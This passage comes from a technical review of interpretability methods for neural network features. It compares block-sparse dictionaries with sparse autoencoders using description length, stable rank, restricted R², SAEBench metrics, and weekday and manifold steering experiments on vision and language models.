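Using measured firing rates would correct part of this for both kinds of dictionary. Fel and colleagues already use them in the coordinate term, but not in the support term. Ayonrinde and colleagues compute the entropy of each atom's scores, which accounts for differences in how often atoms fire. To account for atoms that fire together, the code would also have to predict one atom's activity from another's.

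### Results on DINOv3

The Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3 activations at block sizes of 2 to 4. The best size got smaller as the dictionary got wider, and the pattern was similar at all four error levels. The Group Lasso version could use the largest blocks, but it needed a longer description of the residual.

For the Vanilla version, which has a free encoder and decoder, the best size was between 1 and 3. A size of 1 is a single direction, so single directions were sometimes best, although Fel and colleagues state that all three versions describe activations more compactly than single directions do. They attribute the smaller sizes to the Vanilla version's freedom to spread structure across atoms.

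The scaling of the directions may be another reason. The Vanilla version limits the total squared length of a block's directions to 1. If four directions share this total equally, each has length 1/2, so its scores must be twice as large as those of a single unit-length atom to make the same contribution. The formula then adds one bit per coordinate, which would put larger blocks at a disadvantage. The Grassmannian version avoids this because all its directions have unit length.

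Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and the grid of block sizes is coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

### Does the gain survive with equal numbers of stored vectors?

Like the R² sweep, the published comparison holds G and k fixed, so blocks of four have four times as many stored vectors and coordinates as single directions. Both choose k units out of G, so their support terms are equal. The comparison does not include the 500-bit saving that is the paper's main argument for blocks.

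The blocks need fewer bits in total because the smaller residual saves more bits than the extra coordinates add. This is better evidence than a higher R², which doesn't count the bits for the extra coordinates. But it does not show that grouping directions into blocks is better than adding the same number of separate atoms.

A more demanding test would compare the dictionary of 8,192 four-dimensional blocks, 16 active, with one of 32,768 atoms, 64 active. The sweep includes both, but Fel and colleagues do not report this comparison. The blocks would probably score better under their formula, because labeling the active atoms takes about 500 more bits than labeling the active blocks. If the residual is spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, the atoms would have to leave about 2.5 times less variance unexplained to make up for those bits, for example 20% where the blocks leave 50%. The result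 would then depend almost entirely on the support term, and therefore on whether that term's uniform code is realistic.

It would be even fairer to choose the best G and k for each block size and compare the shortest descriptions. The existing sweep is too narrow for that because it doesn't test single directions with more than 64 numbers.

The Gaussian code can count against blocks or in their favor. For a given variance, a Gaussian variable takes more bits to transmit than any other, so the formula overestimates the bits needed for coordinates that lie on a curve, which counts against blocks. But Fel and colleagues also smooth the formula, replacing ½ log₂(σ²/δ) with ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ), so that the number of bits does not change abruptly as a variance crosses δ. Suppose the target is 80% of the variance and a larger block raises R² from 85% to 90%. Under the original formula, this improvement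 does not reduce the number of bits, because both dictionaries already meet the target. Under the smoothed formula, it reduces the number by about 85 if the residual is evenly spread.

The agreement between error levels is more reassuring. Tightening the allowed error from 20% to 1% adds about 2.2 bits to every coordinate whose variance is above the limit, and larger blocks have more coordinates to encode. Fel and colleagues still found the shortest descriptions at moderate block sizes.

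None of this shows that a block dictionary is a short description in absolute terms. The same formula also gives the description length with no dictionary, when the residual is the activation itself. At the 20% level, that length is at most 768 × ½ log₂ 5, or about 890 bits, and it is less if some directions have much more variance than others. A dictionary that uses 664 bits for labels would have to encode everything else in at most about 226 bits to match this baseline, so any such comparison should include it.

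### How many dimensions does a block use?

Description length selects one block size for the whole dictionary. To find out how many dimensions each block uses, Fel and colleagues compute its stable rank, which is the total variance of the block's scores divided by the variance along their largest principal axis. A block with variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 along its four axes has a stable rank of 8/4 = 2. If all four variances were equal, the stable rank would be 4, and if three of them were zero, it would be 1. (One passage in the paper applies the formula to the covariance matrix, which would square the variances first and give 1.4 in the first example.)

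In DINOv3, the mean stable rank levelled off near 3, even for blocks with 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts in vision models are two- to four-dimensional. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports a higher mean stable rank in a robot model, about 5.3 for blocks of 16.

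The figure of 3 depends heavily on the choice of measure. Stable rank gives little weight to axes with small variances. A block with a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.13 along each of the other fifteen has a stable rank of about 3, even though it uses all sixteen. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances and would be about 11 for this block. In real blocks, the effective rank was 60% to 66% of the 16 available dimensions, or roughly 10, for the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions. It was near 3 only for the Group Lasso version.

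Both measures count the dimensions that a feature spreads over, so they are closer to its embedding dimension than to its intrinsic dimension. For example, Fel and colleagues found a block in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to curves at every orientation. Orientation is a single angle, but the block's activity contains several cycles of it, and the three strongest hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If each cycle divides its variance equally between two axes, the stable rank is about 3.4, even though the feature has only one degree of freedom.

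A block can have a stable rank of 3 without containing any multidimensional feature. In tests on synthetic data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of three that each combined up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. The opposite error is also possible, because a feature split between two blocks can make each block look smaller than the feature is.

One remedy would be to let block sizes vary within a dictionary. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this with a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. When they selected the blocks with the longest score vectors, three-dimensional blocks were chosen too often. Dividing each length by its expected length favored one-dimensional blocks too much. Subtracting a penalty proportional to block size, an idea borrowed from description length, also failed. They calculated that mixed block sizes would have a lower loss than equal ones if each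 feature were assigned to the right block, but training did not find that assignment. Once a feature had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time.

### Language models

No one appears to have repeated the description-length analysis on a language model. A second unreviewed model card for Qwen3-8B, *bsf_071226* (2026), gives enough figures for a rough calculation. A dictionary with 16 active blocks out of 2,048 explained 84.8% of the variance, and an SAE with 80 active atoms out of about 65,000 explained 80.3%. Each block had 64 dimensions, so the blocks used 1,024 numbers per activation against the SAE's 80. This is their cost at 5 bits per number:

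| | Labels | Numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 single atoms | 885 bits | 400 bits | 1,285 bits |
| 16 blocks of 64 | 132 bits | 5,120 bits | 5,252 bits |

The blocks need about 750 fewer bits for labels but 944 extra numbers, so they use fewer bits overall only if each extra number takes less than 0.8 bits, or somewhat more once the smaller residual is counted. The block dictionary also stores about twice as many vectors as the SAE. But blocks of 64 are far larger than the sizes that did best on DINOv3, so we can't infer much from this calculation about how small blocks would do on a language model.

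## Does one learned unit recover a whole feature?

Explained variance and description length measure how well a whole dictionary accounts for whole activations. Neither shows whether a researcher could pick out and study a unit in the dictionary that represents a feature such as the day of the week. Suppose eight atoms sit at equal angles around a circle and only the nearest one is active for each point. Together they reconstruct 95% of the circle's variance. Each atom covers only an eighth of the circle, so any two reconstruct just 24%, even though two directions are enough to span the circle's plane.

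### Restricted R²

Bhalla and colleagues measure this with restricted R², the share of one feature's variance that a small fixed set of atoms reconstructs by itself. On synthetic data, where the contribution m of each feature is known, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the SAE on the full activations, with all their features mixed together, and keep the ones in which the chosen feature is present.
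2. Find the atom whose direction explains the most variance in m. Remove the part of m along that direction, find the atom that explains most of what remains, and continue until there are n atoms.
3. Set the scores of all other atoms to zero and decode, which gives a partial reconstruction m̂.
4. Compare m̂ with m:

restricted R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² ÷ Σ‖m − m̄‖²

The search selects atoms by their directions, but the reconstruction uses the scores the SAE gave them. Two atoms can therefore span the right plane and still reconstruct the feature poorly if the encoder leaves them inactive or also uses them for other features.

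The natural value of n is the feature's embedding dimension, but this is a harsh standard for an SAE whose scores cannot be negative, because it may need two opposed atoms for each axis. For a circle, whose embedding dimension is two, two of these atoms reach a restricted R² of 50% and all four reach 100%. The whole curve of restricted R² against n is therefore more informative than its value at a single n.

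### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In *capture*, a fixed group of atoms, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point. The same atoms are active for every day of the week, and only their scores change.
- In *shattering*, each atom is active on its own patch of the manifold, with little overlap. There is one atom for Tuesday and another for Wednesday.
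- In *dilution*, several atoms are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Atoms for Tuesday, for the early part of the week and for working days might all be active together, and no small group is enough for the whole week.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, and all three are compatible with a low total error.

They also prove a theorem about when capture is guaranteed. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, the dictionary contains k atoms that span this subspace, and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with an error of at most λ. If no two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine similarity of magnitude greater than μ, and

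μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then those k atoms reconstruct every point by themselves, with an error of at most a constant times λ. The condition on μ is called incoherence. It ensures that the other atoms point in directions too different to stand in for the right ones.

The limit is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a sphere and 1/15 for a feature that fills eight dimensions, such as the number helix. These limits are strict for a large dictionary. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the most similar pair typically has a cosine of about 0.38, which exceeds even the limit for a circle.

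The theorem also assumes an idealized procedure that chooses the atoms one by one and allows negative scores. If scores must be non-negative, an SAE needs at least three atoms in the plane of a circle centred on the origin. Among any three directions in a plane, at least two have a cosine of magnitude 0.5 or more, so the incoherence condition rules out every set of atoms such an SAE could use in that plane. A circle far enough from the origin avoids this problem because its points can all have positive coordinates.

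### How often do SAEs capture a manifold?

Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each one in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same size. Each activation was the sum of points on four manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time.

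Restricted R² peaked when about four of the SAE's atoms were active. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and when many more were active, each point had redundant active atoms, which is called dilution. Bhalla and colleagues call the range in between the capture regime.

The position of the peak is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of capture. The eight types have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so four manifolds occupy about ten dimensions, but four active atoms allow only one per manifold. If only one atom is active at a time for a circle, the best two atoms can reach a restricted R² of at most 50%. The peak therefore probably reflects a compromise between too few and too many atoms, rather than the SAE capturing most of the manifolds.

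The language model test used SAEs of five designs, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: a standard SAE with a penalty on the scores, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which also trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. The analysis included only the 16 of the 25 listed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. A feature's contribution m is unknown in a real network, so the test used sentences in which mainly one concept varied, such as a person's age, the temperature, the year or the colour that a code stands for.

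Averaged over concepts and SAEs, restricted R² kept rising as atoms were added, and levelled off only when their number was well above the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. The atoms for calendar years are consistent with this. In most SAEs, some responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

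Non-negative scores can explain part of the excess because they can double the number of atoms needed. The listed embedding dimensions may also be too low. Bhalla and colleagues list ages and temperatures as lines, but both are numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the same model represents numbers on circles with several periods. If ages also vary along those circles, an SAE that uses eight atoms for age might be capturing the feature rather than diluting it.

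They also found that the atoms' directions matched poorly between SAEs, but the patterns of activity matched well on points from a single manifold. They take this as a sign that SAEs share the geometry but not the individual atoms. However, the activity patterns of any two SAEs that reconstruct a manifold accurately should agree to some extent.

### Regrouping the atoms afterwards

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many atoms, a researcher can try to find the group and study it as a whole. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

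p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between atoms i and j when the activity of all the others is held fixed. It is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given the rest. For example, two atoms that are correlated only because both tend to be active with a general weather atom would have a coupling of zero.

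The signs of the couplings also distinguish the three regimes. Atoms that capture a manifold have positive couplings, atoms that shatter it have negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. The method clusters atoms by the size of their couplings and ignores the sign, so that it can find groups in all three regimes. It then checks whether each group's scores vary along only a few dimensions. On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly with roughly 8 to 16 active atoms.

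Earlier searches had grouped atoms by cosine similarity, so Bhalla and colleagues compared it with four other methods on Llama. They took the three most relevant atoms for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings separated the three groups most clearly, along with a simpler measure of how often one atom is active when another is. Cosine similarity did not separate them clearly. Atoms that capture a plane can be perpendicular to each other, and atoms that cover different parts of a manifold can point in very different directions. In Goodfire's example, one atom is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of the temperature manifold.

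The comparison used only nine atoms, and the way they were selected may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If they came from the same greedy search as in restricted R², the search removed each chosen atom's direction before picking the next, which favours atoms that point in different directions. Cosine clustering did find the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, so it can work when closely spaced atoms cover a circle. The comparison also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

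The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias in a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 atoms. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But couplings remove only indirect correlations. If storms and official warnings often occur in the same texts, their atoms can have a strong direct coupling even if they represent separate features. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call regrouping a workaround until methods exist that learn geometric units directly.

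### Do blocks recover whole features?

Fel and colleagues tested such methods on similar synthetic data. They used 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them line segments and half curved manifolds or disks, and each activation combined four. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present, and computed the restricted R² of that block alone. For the TopK SAE, they used as many atoms as the feature has dimensions. These are the averages over features:

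| Method | Restricted R² | After modification |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the active subspaces | 0.99 | – |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The modifications make the other methods more like a block dictionary by adding signed scores and block selection to SMixAE and an additive decoder to the mixture of factor analyzers.

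A weakness of this test is that Fel and colleagues generated the data from the additive mixture of manifolds, the same model they derived the block method from. The features are equally common, occur in random combinations and have no hierarchy. The tuning also suited the blocks, since the best Vanilla version had four active blocks, matching the number of features present, and each block had four dimensions, enough for any feature in the test.

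Training could still have failed, because it had to discover which directions belong together, something the earlier group SAEs never did reliably. The result shows that block dictionaries can find multidimensional features if those features exist and combine by addition, but not that real networks contain them.

The SAE's score of 0.53 is also hard to interpret. Half of the features were lines, which a single atom with signed scores should recover. If the SAE recovered all the lines perfectly, its average on the other features would be only 0.06. If it did better on those, it must have recovered the lines imperfectly, and curvature would not fully explain its failure.

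A block can also have a high restricted R² when it represents more than one feature. For example, if a block contains two unrelated features, each a line, that rarely occur together, it can reconstruct each almost perfectly and score well on both. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that combined unrelated features in this way, so restricted R² should be paired with a measure of how many features a block responds to.

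### A benchmark where every feature is a direction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make the opposite assumption in *SynthSAEBench*, an independent test. Their synthetic activations combine 16,384 one-dimensional features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and many belong to hierarchies, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be present only when "dog" is. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 atoms, because an SAE for a real language model probably also has fewer atoms than the model has features.

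No SAE design recovered the features perfectly, even though every feature was a direction. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select atoms one by one to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to superposition, arguing that the more flexible Matching Pursuit encoder can use interference between features to lower the error without learning the features.

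An SAE's failure to recover a feature in a single unit is weak evidence that the feature is curved, because hierarchies and correlations can also cause this failure.

The benchmark would be a demanding test for blocks because its hierarchies contain sets of four features that never occur together, such as different kinds of the same animal. A block of four could represent a whole set and look like a four-dimensional feature, although each member is a separate direction. The block would also score well on restricted R² for each member.

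*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to check evaluation metrics. Besides 35 ordinary SAEs, it includes a perfect one built from the true features and three deliberately damaged ones, such as one with shuffled decoder directions. Tests of blocks could use the same controls. A useful recovery score should be near its maximum for the perfect SAE and much lower for the shuffled one.

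### One block for curves in a real network

The best evidence that a block can recover a whole feature in a real network comes from the vision model InceptionV1. Its early layers contain well-studied neurons that detect curves, each at a narrow range of orientations. SAE atoms trained on the same model divide the orientations similarly, with fewer gaps. By contrast, Fel and colleagues found a single block, in a Grassmannian dictionary with 16-dimensional blocks, that is active at every orientation.

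They showed the network artificial curves rotated through 360° and split the block's output into harmonics. The first three, which repeat every 360°, 180° and 120°, account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic could explain an earlier observation that some families of curve detectors respond the same way to a curve and its 180° rotation.

A Fourier analysis can assign some variance to higher harmonics even when the data contains only noise there, so Fel and colleagues ran a control. They kept the first harmonic of the input, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each held about 0.04% of the variance, several hundred times less than in the real data.

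This rules out white noise as the source, but the harmonics could still come from the shape of each neuron's response. A neuron that responds to a narrow range of orientations has a bump-shaped response, and a bump on a circle always contains higher harmonics, which generally become weaker as their frequency rises. The observed shares follow this pattern, with 7% for the fourth harmonic. The harmonics are real properties of the response, but the network need not compute them as separate signals. A control with smooth, bump-shaped responses would test whether the shape alone explains the shares.

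The block also exaggerates the first harmonic's share of the variance, which makes the feature look more like a plain circle than it is. In the network's own response to curves, the first harmonic holds 44% of the variance, the second 26% and the third 17%.

The InceptionV1 result is still better evidence than the synthetic scores, because nobody designed the network to satisfy the block method's assumptions, and researchers had mapped its curve detectors long before. But it is only one block for one feature, and a continuous variable was already the obvious explanation for that feature.

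Fel and colleagues also ran a broader test on DINOv3. For each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they looked for the single block or atom that best detected it. Blocks did better than atoms at every active count, and larger blocks had a larger advantage. However, they used the class labels to fit a direction inside each block. A larger block has more directions to choose from, so some of the advantage would appear even if the blocks contained no coherent features.

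### Fragments of a manifold or separate features?

Bhalla and colleagues interpret a group of atoms that covers a circle as fragments of one feature. But each atom could instead correctly represent a separate one-dimensional feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, cites a construction by Prieto and colleagues in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features produces a similar circle. A block that spans this circle's plane would have a restricted R² close to 1 for the circle as a whole, so recovery scores cannot distinguish the two interpretations.

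Dilution may have another explanation. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a large enough SAE will recover both broad features and the narrower ones they contain. In their tests on text-embedding models, recovery at every level of three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 atoms. An SAE with atoms for both a decade and a particular year would activate several overlapping atoms for each date. This would look like dilution, even though each atom would represent a separate sensible feature.

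The uniqueness theorem requires every combination of features, up to the maximum number active at once, to occur somewhere in the data. Seven separate weekday features would violate this condition if no activation represents two days at once. The theorem therefore cannot show that seven directions, rather than a plane, are the correct description of the days of the week.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* treats a description in terms of discrete features and their interactions as equivalent, in some cases, to one in terms of a continuous manifold and its transformations. In its study of line breaking, the dictionary features were useful for finding the mechanism, but they split it into many small pieces and interactions. The paper calls this splitting a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

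## Does a closer fit say more about what the network does?

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but a network's output can depend on some directions far more than on others. Suppose an activation has a variance of 99 along one direction, u, and 1 along a perpendicular direction, w, and the next layer depends only on w. A dictionary that reconstructs u perfectly and drops w explains 99% of the variance but removes all the information the next layer uses. Keeping w and dropping u would leave the output unchanged, even though it explains only 1% of the variance.

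For a small error e = x − x̂, the change in the network's loss is approximately

−g · e + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Squared error is a reliable guide to this change only if g · e averages out to zero and H is equally large in every direction, and there is no reason to expect that of a real network. In GPT-J's additions, for example, patching in the number helix worked better than patching in a PCA reconstruction that explained at least as much variance.

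### Loss recovered

Researchers therefore also run the network with x̂ in place of x and record how much its cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. To put the rise on a common scale, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, use a score called loss recovered:

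loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the network's normal loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it raises the loss as much as setting the activation to zero.

The same reconstruction can get very different scores depending on the baseline loss H₀. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. If setting the activation to zero gives a baseline loss of 12, the score is 97.8%. If replacing the activation with its average gives a baseline loss of 7, the score is 95%. With a baseline loss of 4, the score is 80%.

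A high baseline also makes real differences look small. In Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison on GPT-2, which used this kind of score, blocks of six scored 98.7% and single atoms 99.6%. The blocks therefore raised the loss about three times as much as the atoms.

The loss is also a poor test of any one feature because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose only one token in 2,000 depends on the weekday plane, and removing the plane raises the loss on each such token by 3. The average loss then rises by 0.0015. If the gap between the normal loss and the baseline is 9, loss recovered falls by less than 0.02 percentage points.

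The loss can also stay the same when the model's other predictions change, since it depends only on the probability of the actual next token. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the replacement. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists it among SAEBench's core metrics, along with the loss score, squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity.

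For a single feature, activation patching is more informative, because it can change that feature alone on the tokens where it matters.

### Do the scores agree?

SAEBench combines loss recovered with seven other metrics. These five are the most relevant here:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on one or a few atoms to detect a labelled concept, such as a person's profession.
- Absorption measures how often a broad atom fails to activate because a narrower atom has taken over part of its concept.
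- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes a few atoms to remove an unwanted association, such as that between gender and profession, from a classifier.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the atoms for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- RAVEL edits atoms to change one fact in the model's output and not others, for example to move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.

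Of these five, only RAVEL tests the language model's own output. The other four use the activations or classifiers trained on them.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. With fewer than 100 active atoms on Gemma, BatchTopK recovered the most loss and Matryoshka came fifth. Yet Matryoshka did best on all five metrics above, especially with 40 to 200 active atoms. Widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 atoms generally improved loss recovered, but worsened absorption for every design and SCR for most. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity (both squared error and loss recovered) is necessary but not sufficient.

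Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests them on two sets of four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The metrics' rankings had a correlation of 0.44 among SAEs that differed widely in design and number of active atoms, but only 0.08 among four similar Matryoshka variants. When the tests deleted the 500 most relevant atoms, SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

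Mean squared error separated the SAEs more cleanly than any of the other metrics. It is therefore a precise measure, but it could still measure the wrong thing. The audit also estimates how large a difference between two single runs must be to count as reliable. For TPP with 50 deleted atoms, the threshold is 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094. For a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets and five atoms, it is 0.008.

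Applying SAEBench to blocks would require a rule for counting them, because a classifier that uses one block of four atoms has as many inputs as a classifier that uses four separate atoms. Most of SAEBench's labelled concepts are categories, such as professions, so a dictionary that represented circles well might not score much higher.

### How much error can a task tolerate?

Fel and colleagues damaged DINOv3's activations until they stopped being useful. They first trained linear probes on clean activations to classify images, label the regions of a scene, and estimate depth. They then froze the probes, rounded every entry in the activations to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, and gave the probes the rounded activations. They tried 13 steps, from 0 to 7.

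Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected down to an R² of about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. Rounding with a step of Δ leaves a squared error of about Δ²/12 per entry, so if the entries have a variance of about 1, an R² of 0.8 corresponds to a step of roughly 1.5. Almost every entry then becomes −1.5, 0 or 1.5, which means the probes still work after very coarse rounding.

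A dictionary with the same R² may harm performance on these tasks more than rounding does. Rounding spreads small errors over all 768 entries, and much of this error cancels out when a probe sums many entries. A dictionary can miss a whole feature. If depth estimation relied on a feature that held 2% of the variance, a dictionary could miss that feature and still reach an R² of 0.98, but depth estimation from its reconstructions would fail. An R² of 0.8 is a reasonable error level for comparing description lengths, but it does not guarantee that a dictionary above it preserves the information a task needs.

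A more direct experiment trained new probes on the dictionaries' scores. These probes classified better than probes trained on the raw activations, and came close to them at segmentation and depth estimation. But a new probe can adapt to whatever the dictionary preserves, while a network's later layers cannot. No layers follow DINOv3's final layer, so both experiments test what a user can read from the activations, not how the network computes.

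### Detecting a concept and controlling it

The same limitation applies to the ImageNet class detectors, which did better with blocks than with single atoms. To choose a detector for each class, Fel and colleagues scored every image by a block's largest reading among the image's 196 patches, then kept the block with the highest F1. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of the class's images that are detected. A high F1 shows that the block contains information about the class, but not that the network uses that information.

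They also found that the activity of blocks varied more smoothly across an image than that of single directions. With 64 active units, the maps for blocks of four were about five times as smooth. Part of this difference comes from the measure, which uses the length of the vector formed by a block's scores. That length can stay constant from patch to patch while the individual scores change.

A test with rendered scenes gives better evidence of what a block responds to. Fel and colleagues moved a simulated sun around twelve 3D models and searched for blocks whose activity followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of light on the object at every height of the sun, and another tracked cast shadows. Both were active for all twelve models, so they were not responding to a particular shape.

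The researchers also tried to change the output of the image generator SDXL. They prompted it for a pretzel and, for four steps of generation, held a "pretzel" block at different values taken from real activations. The pictures changed with the position in the block, which suggests that SDXL uses the information there. But the results are example images, with no score and no comparison with edits to a similar number of single atoms.

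### Moving a weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues report scores and baselines for their interventions on weekdays and months. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as by guessing, although its activations contain clear circles for both weekdays and months. So a circle in the activations is not evidence that the network can use it for calendar arithmetic.

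To edit the day in a prompt, they took the activations at the token that names it and followed these steps:

1. Find the first five principal components, and let W be the matrix that reads them from an activation.
2. Use linear regression to fit a probe P that maps these five numbers to the day's position on a unit circle.
3. Choose a different day, with position c on the circle.
4. Replace the activation with one that has position c and is otherwise equal to the average activation x̄ over all prompts:

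x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄)

P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a position on the circle back into five components. Averaging everything else prevents other traces of the original day from interfering.

The score is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day or month, averaged over 294 edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months. A negative score means success, because the new answer then has the higher logit. The three baselines were replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month, replacing only its first five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average.

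In the early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation and usually better than replacing the five components. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

The circle edit's advantage over the five-component edit is less impressive than it looks, because the two edits treated the rest of the activation differently. The circle's plane lies inside the space of the five components, so it cannot contain more information about the day than they do. The circle edit set everything outside that plane to the average, while the five-component edit left everything outside the five components unchanged, including any other traces of the original day. A fairer baseline would replace the five components and set the rest to the average.

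Engels and colleagues also built a probe from the weekday plane that they had found by clustering SAE atoms at layer 8 of Mistral. They compared it with the ordinary circular probe, fitted to the principal components at the same layer, and then used both probes at layer 6 without refitting them:

| Probe fitted at layer 8 | Score at layer 8 | Score at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circular probe | −2.58 | 0.029 |
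| Probe in the SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The ordinary probe was slightly better at its own layer but failed at layer 6, where its score was near zero, as expected if the edit erased the old day without supplying the new one. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found a truer, or at least more robust, feature. The amount of data could also explain the difference, since the SAE was trained on over a billion tokens and the ordinary probe was fitted to 49 prompts. In either case, a plane found without any weekday labels controlled the answer at both layers, which is good evidence that the clustering found something the model uses.

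They also placed the activation at points across the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to 2 from the centre. At layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. They take this as a sign that the model treats the circle as a multidimensional representation, with the day encoded in the angle.

However, seven separate directions would give the same result. Suppose later layers take the dot product of the activation with one unit direction for each day and choose the day with the largest. For an activation at distance r from the origin and angle θ, the dot product with the direction at angle θᵢ is r cos(θ − θᵢ). For any r > 0, this is largest for the day nearest in angle, so the plane divides into seven wedges and only the angle affects the choice.

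### Steering along a curve or a straight line

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape within the subspace matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through these averages in a 64-dimensional space. They fitted another curve through the average output distributions for the same answers.

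To change an answer from Tuesday to Friday, linear steering moves the activation along the straight line between the two averages. Manifold steering follows the curve, which passes through Wednesday and Thursday. At 50 points on each path, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output distribution p was from the nearest distribution q on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

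This distance is zero if the two distributions are identical. A low total along the path means the model's outputs stay close to those it produces without intervention.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, then measured how closely these activations followed the activation curve. The table gives both sets of results:

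| Task | Output distance, curve | Output distance, straight line | R² with the activation curve, path found from outputs | R² with the activation curve, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The distance was 2.8 times smaller on average with manifold steering. On the curve, probability moved steadily from one value to the next. On the straight line, it often jumped between values that are not neighbours, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, all unrelated tokens combined sometimes had a higher probability than any single value.

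The advantage is partly built in, because the activation curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer and the output curve passes through the average output for the same answers. Replacing an activation with the average for Wednesday should therefore produce something close to the usual output for Wednesday. A harder test would compare the smooth curve with a path of straight segments joining each average to the next. If the segments did as well, the network's behaviour would give no reason to prefer a curve to a list of points.

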